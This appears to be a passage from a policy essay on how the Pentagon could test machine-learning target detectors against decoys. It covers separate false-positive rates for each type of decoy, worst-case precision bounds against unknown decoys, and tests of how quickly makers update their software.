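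The false-positive rate can't be calculated from precision and recall alone. If both are 90%, the false-positive rate is 10% when the test had one fake per real target, and 1% when it had ten. A commander may therefore be unable to predict the detector's precision in the field from a test report that follows the manual, unless the report also gives the number of real targets and fakes.

The Department's guidebook for developmental testing, which takes place while a system is still being built, covers some of these problems. It warns that accuracy can mislead, and tells testers to check that their measures reflect what matters to the system's users. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) likewise warns that technical measures may not correspond directly to performance in operations.

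The guidebook is less helpful on what mix of objects the test data should contain. It calls for data that are "representative with respect to frequency and co-occurrence of categories and situations". This is sensible for civilian traffic, which testers can count, but for decoys it would mean reproducing a frequency that the enemy has not yet chosen. The manual has a similar weakness, since it suggests measuring how closely the test data match the real operating environment.

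Neither document prevents testers from reporting a separate rate for each kind of decoy. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how. The Pentagon could therefore require separate rates by adding them to the manual's list of measures, and explain in the guidebook how to calculate precision for different mixes of targets and decoys.

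### Decoys nobody has invented yet

An acceptance test can include only decoys that already exist. Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% for every known decoy, and the enemy then builds one that fools it half the time. With ten of these per real target, precision is 15%. Singh's main result is that no finite test can rule out an attacker who stays inactive until the system has been certified.

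Testers could hire a team to invent new decoys, but this would only partly answer the objection. If the team makes 59 designs and none fools the detector, the testers might conclude that fewer than 5% of possible designs would work. But an enemy doesn't choose designs at random. If 5% of designs work, an enemy who can test them has an even chance of finding one within 14 attempts. Metinvest already does something similar when it redesigns decoys that fail to attract fire.

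The objection therefore rules out promising a fixed precision in war, but not a narrower promise about specified types and numbers of decoys. If the false-positive rate for plywood decoys is at most 1%, then ten of them per real target will waste an average of no more than ten shots per 100 real targets. A commander can use that figure to decide how much ammunition to carry, and the defender can use it to set a worst-case threshold. The defender can also infer that the enemy would need better decoys than plywood ones to do much more damage.

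Testers can calculate an upper limit on the harm from an unknown decoy design, because the worst it can do is fool the detector every time. In the example with ten plywood decoys per real target, precision is at least 90%. If the enemy also adds perfect decoys, which always fool the detector, precision is at least 82% with one for every ten real targets, 50% with eight, and 30% with 20. The buyer still has to guess how many perfect decoys the enemy could afford, but not what they look like. The limit on losses would have to be stricter for a search munition, since one mistake ends its search.

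The contract can also require a test of how quickly the maker responds to a new decoy. The directive requires tests to confirm that a weapon's software "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Testers could present an unfamiliar decoy and measure how long the maker takes to bring the false-positive rate for that decoy below the limit. If units waste 20 shots a day on the decoy until the software is updated, they will waste 200 shots if the update takes ten days and 600 if it takes 30.

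After the update, testers must remeasure the rates for real targets and older decoys, because software that learns to reject a new inflatable may also start to reject real launchers. They can reuse recordings from the first test only if the maker has never had access to them. The manual already requires testers to withhold a separate set of data from developers.
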